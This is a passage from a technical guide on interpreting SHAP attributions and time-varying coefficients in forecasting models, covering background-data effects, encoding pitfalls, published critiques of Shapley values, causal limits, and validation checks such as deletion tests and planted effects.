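The date's SHAP value of 29.7 in model A also depends on how far back the background data go. If the analyst uses only the last 20 periods, the average date is 90.5 and the SHAP value falls to 0.6 × 9.5 = 5.7. The model and its forecast of 60 stay the same, but the reference forecast rises from 30.3 to 54.3. A holiday effect of −8 would look small next to a date value of 29.7 but large next to one of 5.7.

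The background period also changes the shape of a SHAP plot over time. Model A's forecast rises by 0.6 every period, but the date's SHAP value can follow quite different paths:

| Background data | SHAP value, period 50 | SHAP value, period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Periods 1 to 100 for every forecast | −0.3 | 29.7 |
| All periods up to the forecast date | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Latest 20 periods up to the forecast date | 5.7 | 5.7 |

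A reader who saw only the last version might think that the date had no growing influence on the forecast.

Sudden shifts in the mean cause similar trouble. Suppose a series averaged 50 for its first 50 periods and 80 for the 50 since, and the model gives the latest value a weight of 0.9. In a typical period after the shift, the latest value is 80. Measured against the whole history, which averages 65, that value contributes 13.5 in every such period, but it contributes nothing when measured against data from after the shift.

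The long background helps explain why demand is higher than it used to be, and the short one helps explain why today differs from recent days, which is usually what an operator wants to know. For seasonal data, the latest full year is a reasonable default, because a background of a few weeks would mix the season into every explanation. Whichever background is used, the plot needs a label with its first and last dates.

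### Dates paired with the wrong history

When interventional SHAP keeps $t = 100$ and draws $x$ from the 100 past periods, 99 of the 100 combinations never occurred. Most pair a date at the end of the sample with far fewer customers than there were on that date. Other calendar inputs produce similar mismatches, such as an August day with a temperature of −5 °C or a load from 2015 with the year set to 2025. García-García and colleagues warn that economic scenarios of this kind can violate the arrow of time.

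*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of the mismatch. If a third input is the product of the first two, replacing it separately nearly always leaves it unequal to their product.

Conditional SHAP has a different problem with a running index, because each value of the index occurs only once. Suppose a model uses only temperature, and the analyst lists the date as a second input. Only one past observation has the date 7 January 2025, so the average forecast given that date is the forecast for that day. The date therefore determines the forecast as fully as the temperature does, and it gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. The analyst can reduce this credit by averaging over neighbouring dates, but then the result depends on how many dates are included.

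A simpler remedy is to group the date with the inputs that trend with it. In the example, the group's SHAP value is 29.7 in all three models under both versions of SHAP. The analyst gives up the split between the date and those inputs, which the data could not determine.

### Trees after the last training date

A decision tree can split only between dates in its training data, so all later dates fall on the same side of every split as the last training date. Suppose a series follows $0.6t$, and a tree divides periods 1 to 100 into five blocks of 20 and forecasts each block's average. The last block's average is 54.3. With the whole training period as background, the reference forecast is 30.3, so the date's SHAP value is 24.0 from period 81 onwards.

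The tree's SHAP value for the date is still 24.0 in period 150, when the series would have reached 90 if its growth had continued. Model A would forecast 90 and give the date a SHAP value of 59.7. A plot of the tree's SHAP values levels off, which correctly shows that the tree cannot continue a trend, but a reader could mistake this for a sign that growth has ended.

Forests and boosted trees have the same limit. If they combine the date with other inputs, the date's SHAP value can still vary with those inputs, but moving the date further into the future has no effect. For example, if one of these models uses the year, it treats every future year like the last one in its training data. Hours and months don't cause this problem because their values recur.

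Modellers can avoid the ceiling by forecasting the change from one period to the next instead of the level, or by fitting a linear trend and using trees for the remainder. In the first case, the SHAP values explain the forecast change, so a SHAP value of 2 means that the input adds 2 to that change, not to the level.

### Hours and months written as sines and cosines

Numbering the hours from 0 to 23 puts 11 p.m. and midnight at opposite ends of the scale. Modellers often replace the hour $h$ with two inputs, $\sin(2\pi h/24)$ and $\cos(2\pi h/24)$, to place them side by side. The two inputs together locate the hour on a circle, but neither has a useful meaning alone.

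Suppose a model adds $-707\sin(2\pi h/24) - 707\cos(2\pi h/24)$ megawatts to the forecast, which makes load highest at 3 p.m. Both terms average zero over a day, so their SHAP values are as follows:

| Hour | Sine (MW) | Cosine (MW) | Hour as a whole (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0 | +707 | +707 |
| 3 p.m. | +500 | +500 | +1,000 |
| 6 p.m. | +707 | 0 | +707 |
| 9 p.m. | +500 | −500 | 0 |

The hour has the same effect at noon and at 6 p.m., but the plot attributes all of it to the cosine at noon and all of it to the sine at 6 p.m. At 9 p.m. the hour has no effect on the forecast, yet the plot shows two large bars that cancel out. An analyst who reads the bars separately would be explaining how the hour was encoded rather than how it affects the forecast.

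Summing the two SHAP values afterwards gives the right answer in this additive model, but it may not in a network that combines the hour with temperature. The program also runs that network on impossible hours, such as one with the sine of 6 p.m. (−1) and the cosine of midnight (1). It should therefore treat the sine and cosine as one input and replace them together with those of a real hour. The seven yes-or-no markers for the days of the week need the same treatment, since replacing them one at a time can create a day that is both Tuesday and Sunday.

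### Objections to Shapley values as a measure of importance

Some critics object to Shapley explanations of any model, whether or not it contains dates. Kumar and colleagues argue that both ways of removing inputs have serious faults: interventional values depend on impossible inputs, and conditional values change when the analyst lists a redundant copy of an input.

Adding a copy of one input can change the SHAP values of the others. Suppose temperature and the date are the inputs, and the forecast rises above its reference by 4 when only temperature is known, by 6 when only the date is known and by 20 when both are. Temperature's SHAP value is then 9 and the date's is 11. If a perfect copy of the date is added, such as the trending covariate from the first example, temperature's value rises to 10.67, while the date and its copy get 4.67 each, or 9.33 together, even though the model's forecasts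 and the available information are unchanged. Grouping the date with its copy restores the values of 9 and 11, so this objection is strongest when an analyst explains every column separately.

Kumar and colleagues also question how Shapley values divide interactions. If a model multiplies independent inputs that average zero, each input gets an equal share of the forecast, whatever its size. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the forecast is 1 and each gets 0.5. They consider this uninformative for someone who wants to know which change in the data would alter the forecast most. Lowering the first input by 0.1 reduces the forecast only to 0.99, while lowering the second by 0.1 reduces it to zero. One can still defend the equal split, since setting either input to zero would remove the whole product.

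Their clearest example of a misleading SHAP value has a single input. Let the forecast be $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average forecast is 0. At $x = 1$ the forecast reaches its maximum of 2, so the SHAP value is +2. Someone might take this positive value as a reason to raise $x$ further, but any change in $x$ would lower the forecast.

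### When an attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes that example to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP isn't linear when inputs are correlated, because it can credit an input that the model does not use.

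The user wants to know how the model behaves when one input moves a little from its current value, for example whether the forecast rises or falls. The theorem requires two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously over a range wider than the small interval of interest, and some background data lie in that range but outside the interval.
- The possible models include those that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it.

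Under these conditions, no rule based only on the attribution can reliably tell two kinds of local behaviour apart. For any such rule, the lowest success rate over all models of one kind and the lowest over all models of the other add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

A SHAP value also depends on forecasts far from the current input. Suppose half the background days are at 5 °C and half at 15 °C, and three models all forecast 8,000 MW at 5 °C.

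| Model | Effect of one degree more at 5 °C (MW) | Forecast at 15 °C (MW) | SHAP value at 5 °C (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −20 | 7,800 | +100 |
| Second | −20 | 8,200 | −100 |
| Third | +20 | 7,800 | +100 |

The first two models respond to a slightly warmer day in the same way but have opposite SHAP values. The third model has the same SHAP values as the first but responds in the opposite way.

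The first condition excludes a yes-or-no holiday marker. The second excludes linear models, where the slope is the same everywhere and the SHAP value reveals it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition. The theorem describes the worst case, so SHAP may still work well on the models that people train in practice.

To see how often the worst case matters, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used SHAP and other methods to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. Methods that examine only inputs close to the current one did much better on some tables but not on images. None of these tests involved forecasting.

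Two later papers misdescribe the theorem. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says it shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem is about what users can infer from methods with these two properties.

Users can also avoid the problem by running the model again. An operator who wants to know how one more degree would change the forecast can enter 6 °C instead of 5 °C. Checking a whole range takes more runs, and Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how many when the model's output cannot change faster than its input. Five random runs have about a 92 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent response to changes of up to 5 per cent in one input. For ten inputs that may change together, a chance above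 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine how much a user's knowledge of the model can help. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the forecast alone allows. When the data fill the whole input space, interventional SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. A deep enough tree can fit any finite set of observations in tiny leaves without changing the SHAP values at the point of interest.

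They also consider data that lie on a diagonal, where two inputs are always equal. On such data, interventional SHAP is uninformative even for functions that are constant on the cells of a fixed grid, provided that their average is known to be zero. The example with $x = 2t$ is almost this case, since halving $x$ makes it equal to the date. The favourable result for shallow trees is limited, because "informative" requires only that the explanation rule something out, and because the result covers single trees, whereas forecasters usually add up hundreds.

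### No credit for an input that fixes the forecast

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also criticize Shapley values on logical grounds in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. They found classifiers in which a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. The classifiers' inputs are all yes-or-no variables, and every combination is equally likely. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of inputs from four upwards, there is a function of this kind in which an irrelevant input has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

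*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) extends the point to numerical predictions with a two-input example. With invented figures, the example could describe a factory's load. The load is 10 MW if the factory runs on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, it is 12 MW when orders are large and 4 MW when they are small. All four combinations of schedule and order size are equally likely, so the average load is 9 MW.

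Today the factory is on a fixed schedule and orders are large. The schedule alone guarantees a load of 10 MW, whatever the size of the orders. Yet the schedule gets a SHAP value of 0 and the orders get +1. The schedule's value is 0 because adding it first raises the expected load from 9 to 10 MW, adding it after the orders lowers the expected load from 11 to 10 MW, and the two effects cancel.

The Shapley values are calculated correctly, but they describe averages. Finding out what fixed today's forecast takes a different calculation. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) acknowledge that one might reply that the two kinds of importance cannot be compared. They answer that an irrelevant input should still get no importance, because the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction never includes a change to such an input. They also extend the counterexamples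 to inputs and predictions with more than two values.

Marques-Silva and colleagues have changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed and suggests leaving some coalitions out of the calculation. By 2025 they attributed the fault to the payoff and proposed a new one, while keeping Shapley's formula. For instance, a payoff of 1 for coalitions that guarantee the forecast and 0 for all others would give the schedule all the credit. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still cites the usual Shapley scores as a prime example of a lack of rigour.

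Changing almost any input can slightly change a numerical forecast, so nearly all inputs are relevant unless the analyst sets a tolerance. The criticism matters most for alarms and other yes-or-no outputs, where users often want to know which inputs were enough to trigger the result.

### A good predictor that changes nothing

These disputes concern what a model does with its inputs, but even an undisputed explanation of the model can be wrong about the world. Suppose an index of business confidence has a coefficient of 0.5 in a forecast of industrial output. When the index is 10 points above its average, its SHAP value is +5. If the statistics office changes its questionnaire and the index rises by another 10 points, the forecast rises by 5 but output doesn't change. The index predicts output because managers answer the survey with expected orders in mind, so the fact that it moves first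 doesn't mean it causes changes in output.

A coefficient can even have the opposite sign to the causal effect. García-García and colleagues mention the correlation between police numbers and crime, which arises because cities send officers to the districts with the most crime. Suppose crime equals twice a district's underlying risk minus 0.5 for every officer, and the city assigns one officer per unit of risk. Crime is then 1.5 times the number of officers. A forecasting model with a coefficient of +1.5 would forecast crime perfectly, although each officer prevents half a crime.

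If the city later assigns two officers per unit of risk, crime becomes 0.5 times the number of officers, and a time-varying coefficient would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. Someone reading the plot might conclude that the effect of police on crime had changed, even though only the staffing rule changed.

Estimating the causal effect from past records requires several assumptions that forecasting does not. Besides the explicit causal model mentioned in the first section, an analyst needs data on everything that influences both police numbers and crime, which here means risk. These data are not enough if the city follows its rule exactly, because risk and police numbers then move together, like the date and the covariate in the first example. The records must include districts with equal risk but different numbers of officers, and the reason for the difference must not itself affect crime. Finally,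 the effect must stay the same under the policy the city is considering.

Causal Shapley values also use a causal model, but they divide the forecasting model's prediction. In the police example, a district with ten more officers than average would get a causal Shapley value of +15 for police in the model with the coefficient of 1.5, although ten extra officers would prevent five crimes. The values describe effects on the outcome only if the forecasting model's response to its inputs is causal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that users of attribution methods rarely state the assumptions this requires.

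An experiment can replace many of these assumptions. To find out how a heat-pump subsidy affects winter load, a government could give it to 1,000 of 2,000 applicants, chosen at random. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average in income, housing and everything else. If the subsidized households then use 0.2 kW more on average than the others, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the subsidy is the likely reason. The result applies to households that apply for subsidies, and extending it to the whole region requires another assumption.

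Economists cannot assign interest rates at random, so they look for rate changes that were not a response to the economic outlook. Their causal claims are only as strong as the argument that the changes they found meet this condition.

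## Checking an explanation before relying on it

It makes sense to run the quick checks, which find mistakes in the calculation, before the slower ones, which test what the numbers mean. For example, an error that shifts the dates on a plot by an hour should be found before anyone retrains a model 25 times.

### Errors in the calculation

The first check is whether the SHAP values and the reference forecast add up to the model's forecast. If they don't, the program usually explained a different output, such as the logarithm of load, or used a different hour or background data. If they do, that is only weak evidence that the individual values are right. In the example with a forecast of 42 GW, swapping the values of load and the holiday marker would still give a total of −8 GW. Zhao and colleagues tested TempShap with one forward and backward pass on a Transformer that forecasts exchange rates.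 The typical error of a score was about 1.75 times the size of the scores, yet the scores still added up exactly.

The next check is to run the same code on a linear model fitted to the same data, where each SHAP value should equal the coefficient times the input's distance from its reference. Zhao and colleagues did this with linear forecasters on three datasets and got a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values. An estimator that formed coalitions only among related cells had correlations of 0.87 to 0.99. This check can reveal reversed lags, a wrong reference value or a scaling mistake, but not whether too few orders were sampled, because every order gives the same answer in a linear model. The analyst should therefore also try a small model with an interaction, such as the load and holiday equation, for which the code should return +5.5 and −13.5 GW.

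### New samples and retrained models

Repeating the calculation on the same model with new random orders measures the sampling error. For a recurrent network forecasting temperature at Jena, Zhao and colleagues found a typical error of 22 per cent of the size of the scores with one pair of passes, 4.2 per cent with 32 pairs and 3.4 per cent with 64. The centre of the lag profile was already within 0.2 hours of its final position after one pair. Because a summary can stabilise long before the individual scores do, the analyst should repeat the calculation for whichever quantity the report will quote. These errors were measured against a run with 128 pairs, which has sampling error of its own, so the measured error at 64 pairs is about 22 per cent too large.

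Retraining the model several times shows how much an input's contribution varies from one fitted model to another. Suppose temperature contributes between 97 and 103 MW when the analyst repeats the SHAP calculation on one model, but between 60 and 140 MW across ten retrained models. Sampling more feature orders would narrow the first range but not the second. If the ten models make nearly the same forecasts, the data allow several ways of using temperature. The analyst can then report the wider range or group temperature with the inputs whose contributions rise when temperature's falls.

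*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers, or training it on shuffled outcomes, and checking that the explanation changes substantially. It describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient. SHAP values computed by running the model will nearly always pass, because they are calculated from its outputs. The checks are more useful for gradient-based methods and for software that might still be reading an old model's saved forecasts.

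### New background data and another removal rule

SHAP values can change with the background data even when the calculation is correct, so the analyst has to name the background in any claim that depends on it. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, give an example from retail. Three products sell on average 1,180, 117 and 12 units a week. If the background contains equal numbers of weeks for each product and the forecasts match these averages, the reference forecast is 436. The SHAP values for even an ordinary week of the lowest-selling product must then add up to −424. Zhao and Ma avoid this by subtracting each series' own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation.

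Zhao and colleagues also changed TempShap's removal rule. When they replaced cells with random past values instead of averages, the centre of the lag profile moved by at most 1.4 steps. When they used values that were likely given the remaining cells, it moved by about three steps in one case and by one or less in the other eight. These results offer limited reassurance, because most of the profiles were nearly flat, and the centre of a flat profile stays near the middle under almost any rule. Checking whether the inputs under discussion keep their signs and ranks is more informative. Users of path-dependent TreeSHAP have a particular reason to try another rule, because *Explaining by Removing* (2020) reports that its way of removing inputs does not correspond to any single probability distribution of the data.

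Two methods may also give different explanations because they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests first checking that both explain the same output in the same units of explanation, then comparing their backgrounds and removal rules, and finally measuring each method's sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these steps counts as a real disagreement.

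### Planted effects and the 2020 benchmark

The checks described so far on the trained forecaster have no known right answer. An analyst can run one that does by adding a known effect to the data, training the model on the altered data and seeing whether the explanation shows that effect.

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) did this on a large scale for classification. They built 70 artificial datasets in which each example had 50 variables over 50 time steps. In the basic design, they added 1 to a block of cells in one class and subtracted 1 from the same block in the other. They trained recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks to tell the classes apart, and published results only for networks with an accuracy above 95 per cent. They then applied saliency methods, which score each cell by its influence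 on the output, often using gradients. These methods included sampled Shapley values and two faster variants of SHAP.

Precision was the share of highlighted cells that carried the signal, and recall was the share of signal cells that the method highlighted. The methods usually found the right time steps but then highlighted almost every variable at those steps. In many cases they did little better than a random ranking. For a load forecast, a similar explanation would correctly highlight 6 p.m. yesterday but give temperature, sunlight and past load similar scores when only one of them mattered.

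Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring time and variables separately. Their program masks a whole time step and records how much the saliency scores change. At important steps, it then masks one variable at a time and multiplies the two changes. For a convolutional network on data with a moving block, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.225 to 0.335, a clear gain but still far from the perfect score of 1.

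Later work has changed both the task used in such tests and how the results are interpreted. Zhao and colleagues planted signals at known lags in forecasting data and recovered them, and the SHAPformer team did something similar with artificial load series. Explanations therefore don't always confuse time and variables, though both studies used patterns that suited their own methods. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a Python package for building such tests.

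Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, questioned whether the location of a planted pattern is always the right answer for an explanation. They planted one pattern, such as a pulse or a level shift, in series of 150 steps and scored explanations in two ways. The overlap score measured how well the explanation matched the planted pattern's location. The deletion score compared the model's loss of confidence when they removed the steps with the highest attributions with its loss when they removed those with the lowest. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The overlap score was better for the class with the larger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, while the deletion score was better for the other class in six.

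One possible reason is that a network can recognise a level shift from its edge alone. An explanation that marks only the edge is then faithful to the network but overlaps little with the planted pattern. The analyst should therefore change the planted input and confirm that the forecast responds before scoring an explanation. Baer and colleagues' results are also a reason to score holidays and working days separately, because an average could hide poor explanations of one.

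### A planted price effect in retail sales

Zhao and Ma used a planted effect to test explanations of real sales forecasts. Their data, from the M5 forecasting competition, cover 1,941 days of sales for seven departments at each of ten Walmart stores, or 70 series in all. They trained AutoGluon, which combines statistical and neural forecasters, on the first 1,913 days and used it to forecast the last 28. Its component models are too different for one explanation method, so they trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, to imitate AutoGluon's forecasts and applied TreeSHAP to this surrogate.

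For the test, they invented a price for each product and changed the sales to match. In their example, raising the price from $10 to $11 lowers a day's sales from 102 to 92. They then retrained the surrogate on the altered data and found a correlation of 0.961 between the SHAP values for price and the price effects they had added.

This is good evidence that the SHAP values had the right direction and relative size, but not that their absolute size was right, because halving every value would leave the correlation unchanged. The SHAP values and the known effect did differ in scale, which Zhao and Ma attribute to how they constructed the effect. Regressing the SHAP values on the known effect would test the scale too, since the slope should be 1. The experiment covers only one effect, without interactions, and tests the surrogate instead of the AutoGluon forecaster that the business would use.

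An optional step in the same method can hide how poorly the surrogate imitates AutoGluon. Suppose the reference forecast is 100, the surrogate forecasts 110 with SHAP values of 6 and 4, and AutoGluon forecasts 130. Zhao and Ma's adjustment triples the SHAP values to 18 and 12, so that they add up to the difference of 30 between AutoGluon's forecast and the reference. The total is now correct even though the surrogate missed two thirds of the increase. Zhao and Ma say the adjustment has no theoretical support.

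They also used spectral predictability to study when a surrogate is likely to work. This measure is high when a few regular cycles account for most of a series' variation and low when the variation is spread evenly over all frequencies, as in pure noise. They compared each series' score with that of noise of the same length.

| Level | Series | Above the noise benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Store | 10 | 10 |
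| Department | 7 | 7 |
| Store and department | 70 | 66 |
| Product | 3,049 | 496 |

Series with higher scores had more accurate forecasts, and the surrogate imitated those forecasts more closely. Forecast accuracy and the surrogate's fit both fell sharply for series with scores near the noise benchmark. The 0.961 comes from a level at which most series are fairly regular, so an analyst who explains forecasts for single products should expect a worse fit. A low score is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that a series can't be forecast. If a shop runs promotions on irregular dates, its sales may look like noise, although a model that includes the dates could forecast them well.

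### Deletion tests

Deletion tests don't require knowing the correct explanation in advance, so analysts can use them on real data. The order of deletion has to match the type of score. *TIMING* (2025) distinguishes signed methods, which show whether an input raised or lowered the output, from unsigned methods, which show only the size of its influence. Removing the inputs with the most negative SHAP values should raise the forecast, while removing those with the largest absolute values should reduce accuracy.

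The outcome of the deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted inputs. The earlier two-lag model forecasts 0.8 times the latest value $x_2$ and does not use the older value $x_1$, so with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1.5$ the forecast is 1.2. The ranking whose first deletion leaves the lower forecast scores better on the test.

| Deleted first | Forecast if the average (0) replaces it | Forecast if a likely value replaces it |
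|---|---|---|
| $x_2$, as interventional SHAP ranks them | 0 | 1.44 |
| $x_1$, as conditional SHAP ranks them | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Interventional SHAP wins when the test replaces removed inputs with averages, and conditional SHAP wins when it replaces them with likely values, although the model and data are the same in both columns. TempShap's results are a larger example, with 24 wins in 27 runs falling to 3 under a different replacement rule. *Explainable AI for Trees* had already defined separate versions of its deletion tests in 2019 for masking, resampling and imputing the removed inputs.

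A steep fall in accuracy can also mislead, because deleting cells gives the model an unfamiliar input, which can lower its accuracy whether or not those cells were important. In Ismail and colleagues' benchmark, the methods with the steepest falls mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

Some researchers therefore retrain the model after each deletion so that it can adapt to the gaps. *TimeSliver* (2026) masks all but the highest-scoring time points in both the training and the test data, then averages the accuracy of four retrained networks. Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the test then measures which information is hard to replace, not what the original model used. If a load model relies on one of two identical temperature series, for example, deleting that series does not reduce a retrained model's accuracy, because the model can use the other.

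Retraining probably also favours conditional rankings, since *Explaining by Removing* shows that training an ideal model on each subset of inputs is equivalent to conditional removal. The pattern of deleted inputs can also carry information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that the shape of the deleted area strongly affected the results for images. In a load model, if following the explanation means deleting morning hours on working days and evening hours on holidays, a retrained network can learn the type of day from the gaps alone.

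A reasonable compromise is to run the test with at least two replacement rules and compare the ranking with a random order. If the ranking beats the random order only under the rule used to compute it, it describes how the model behaves under that rule.

### Would constant coefficients produce the same path?

A coefficient path needs different checks, because an estimated path moves even when the true coefficient doesn't. The analyst can measure how much movement noise alone produces by fitting the equation with constant coefficients, generating many artificial series from it with noise similar to that in the real data, and estimating a path for each with the original settings. If the estimated temperature coefficient varies by 15 MW per degree, and only 12 of 1,000 artificial series produce paths that vary as much, noise alone is an unlikely explanation. If 300 do, the plot is not good evidence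 that the true coefficient changed.

If the equation includes lags of the outcome, each artificial series has to use its own earlier values for those lags. The comparison also depends on how the noise is estimated. A coefficient path flexible enough to follow every fluctuation leaves hardly any noise, so the artificial series would be too smooth and the real path would look exceptional. If the coefficient did change, noise estimated from the constant equation would be too large, and the real path would look more ordinary than it is.

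Zhang and Wu show how the simulation can fail. They generated series of 500 values with a constant coefficient of 0.5 on the previous value. The scale of the noise almost doubled over the sample, and large shocks tended to cluster. A common test, which simulated independent noise of constant size, wrongly found a changing coefficient in 21 per cent of the series instead of the intended 10 per cent. When the intended rate was 1 per cent, false alarms were five times too frequent. The simulated noise should therefore keep the changes in size and the clustering of the real residuals, for example by reusing them in blocks taken from nearby dates.

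Zhang and Wu's own test measures how far the estimated path $\tilde b(t)$ lies from its average $\bar b$. In its simplest form, the statistic is

$$T = \int_0^1 \big(\tilde b(t) - \bar b\big)^2\,dt$$

where $t$ runs from the start of the sample to the end. The test compares $T$ with the value to expect from noise, allowing for dependence and changing size. In the same simulation, it gave 10.5 per cent false alarms at the 10 per cent level. Unlike a band for single dates, it gives one answer for the whole path.

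One study related daily hospital admissions in Hong Kong in 1994 and 1995 to air pollution. The researchers concluded that the coefficient on dust changed over time and that the one on nitrogen dioxide could be treated as constant. For dust, the p-value was 0.01, 0.02 or 0.09, depending on how the test weighted different parts of the coefficient's path. For nitrogen dioxide, it was between 0.14 and 0.19, so the test did not detect a change in two years of data, but the effect may still have varied.

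### Smoothing, hindsight and new data

The analyst should also estimate the path with about half and twice the chosen smoothing. Zhang and Wu's test is fairly robust to this choice. Across bandwidths from 0.1 to 0.9 in two simulated models, it accepted a constant coefficient in 87 to 93 per cent of series when the target was 90. The shape of the plotted path is more sensitive to the smoothing. In the Hong Kong study, which uses a bandwidth of 0.13, each estimate draws on about 95 days on either side. A peak that disappears when this is doubled to 190 days may be a real short episode or just noise, so the analyst should not offer an explanation for it without other evidence.

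Plotting the filtered and smoothed estimates together shows how much the estimated path depends on later data. If later data keep revising the filtered estimates in the same direction, the model probably lets the coefficient move too little at each step. Agreement between the two paths is only weak evidence that they are right, since both rely on the same equation and the same assumed step variance.

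Finally, the analyst compares out-of-sample forecasts from the versions with changing and constant coefficients, estimating both at each date from earlier data only. A better fit to past data is not enough, as the simulated food resource showed. Equally accurate forecasts don't prove that the coefficient is constant, because a real change can be too small for modeling it to improve the forecasts. Suppose the coefficient has moved by 0.1 from its constant value and the filtered estimate has a variance of 0.02. With an input of 2, ignoring the change adds 2² × 0.1² = 0.04 to the expected squared error, while estimating it adds 2² × 0.02 = 0.08, so the constant version forecasts better even though the coefficient changed.

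### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Its authors offer it as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. For SHAP values of a load forecast, the entries could look like this:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Network version, training dates; load at 6 p.m. on 7 January in MW, forecast at midnight |
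| Inputs and display | Past 24 loads as one unit, temperature, holiday marker; signed values |
| Reference | 1,000 hours drawn from the previous calendar year |
| Removal rule | Interventional |
| Choice of coalitions | Random orders, each run forwards and backwards |
| Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy player, linearity |
| Approximation | Number of orders, random seeds, spread over repeated runs |
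| Sanity check | Change in the values after randomising the weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | Deletion results under two rules; effect of small input changes |
| Known weaknesses | Temperature is correlated with past load |

The checklist's example, a credit-risk model explained with TreeSHAP, reports no sampling error because the algorithm is exact. But it uses 1,000 background rows, and another 1,000 would give slightly different values. If an input's contribution has a standard deviation of 100 MW across background rows, averaging over 1,000 random rows gives a standard error of about 3 MW. The report should include the rows or the seed that selected them.

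In addition to the items on a general checklist, a report on a forecasting model should state whether the dates on a plot refer to the hour when the model made the forecast or the hour it was predicting, and whether the weather inputs were forecasts or later measurements. If the analyst used a surrogate model, the report should give its error in reproducing the original model's predictions alongside the SHAP values.

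A properly labelled figure of a coefficient path already gives the units, the end of the training data and whether the estimates are filtered or smoothed. Another analyst also needs the full equation, the method and amount of smoothing, and whether the bands cover single dates or the whole path. Statistical offices revise economic series for years, so the report should also give the download date.
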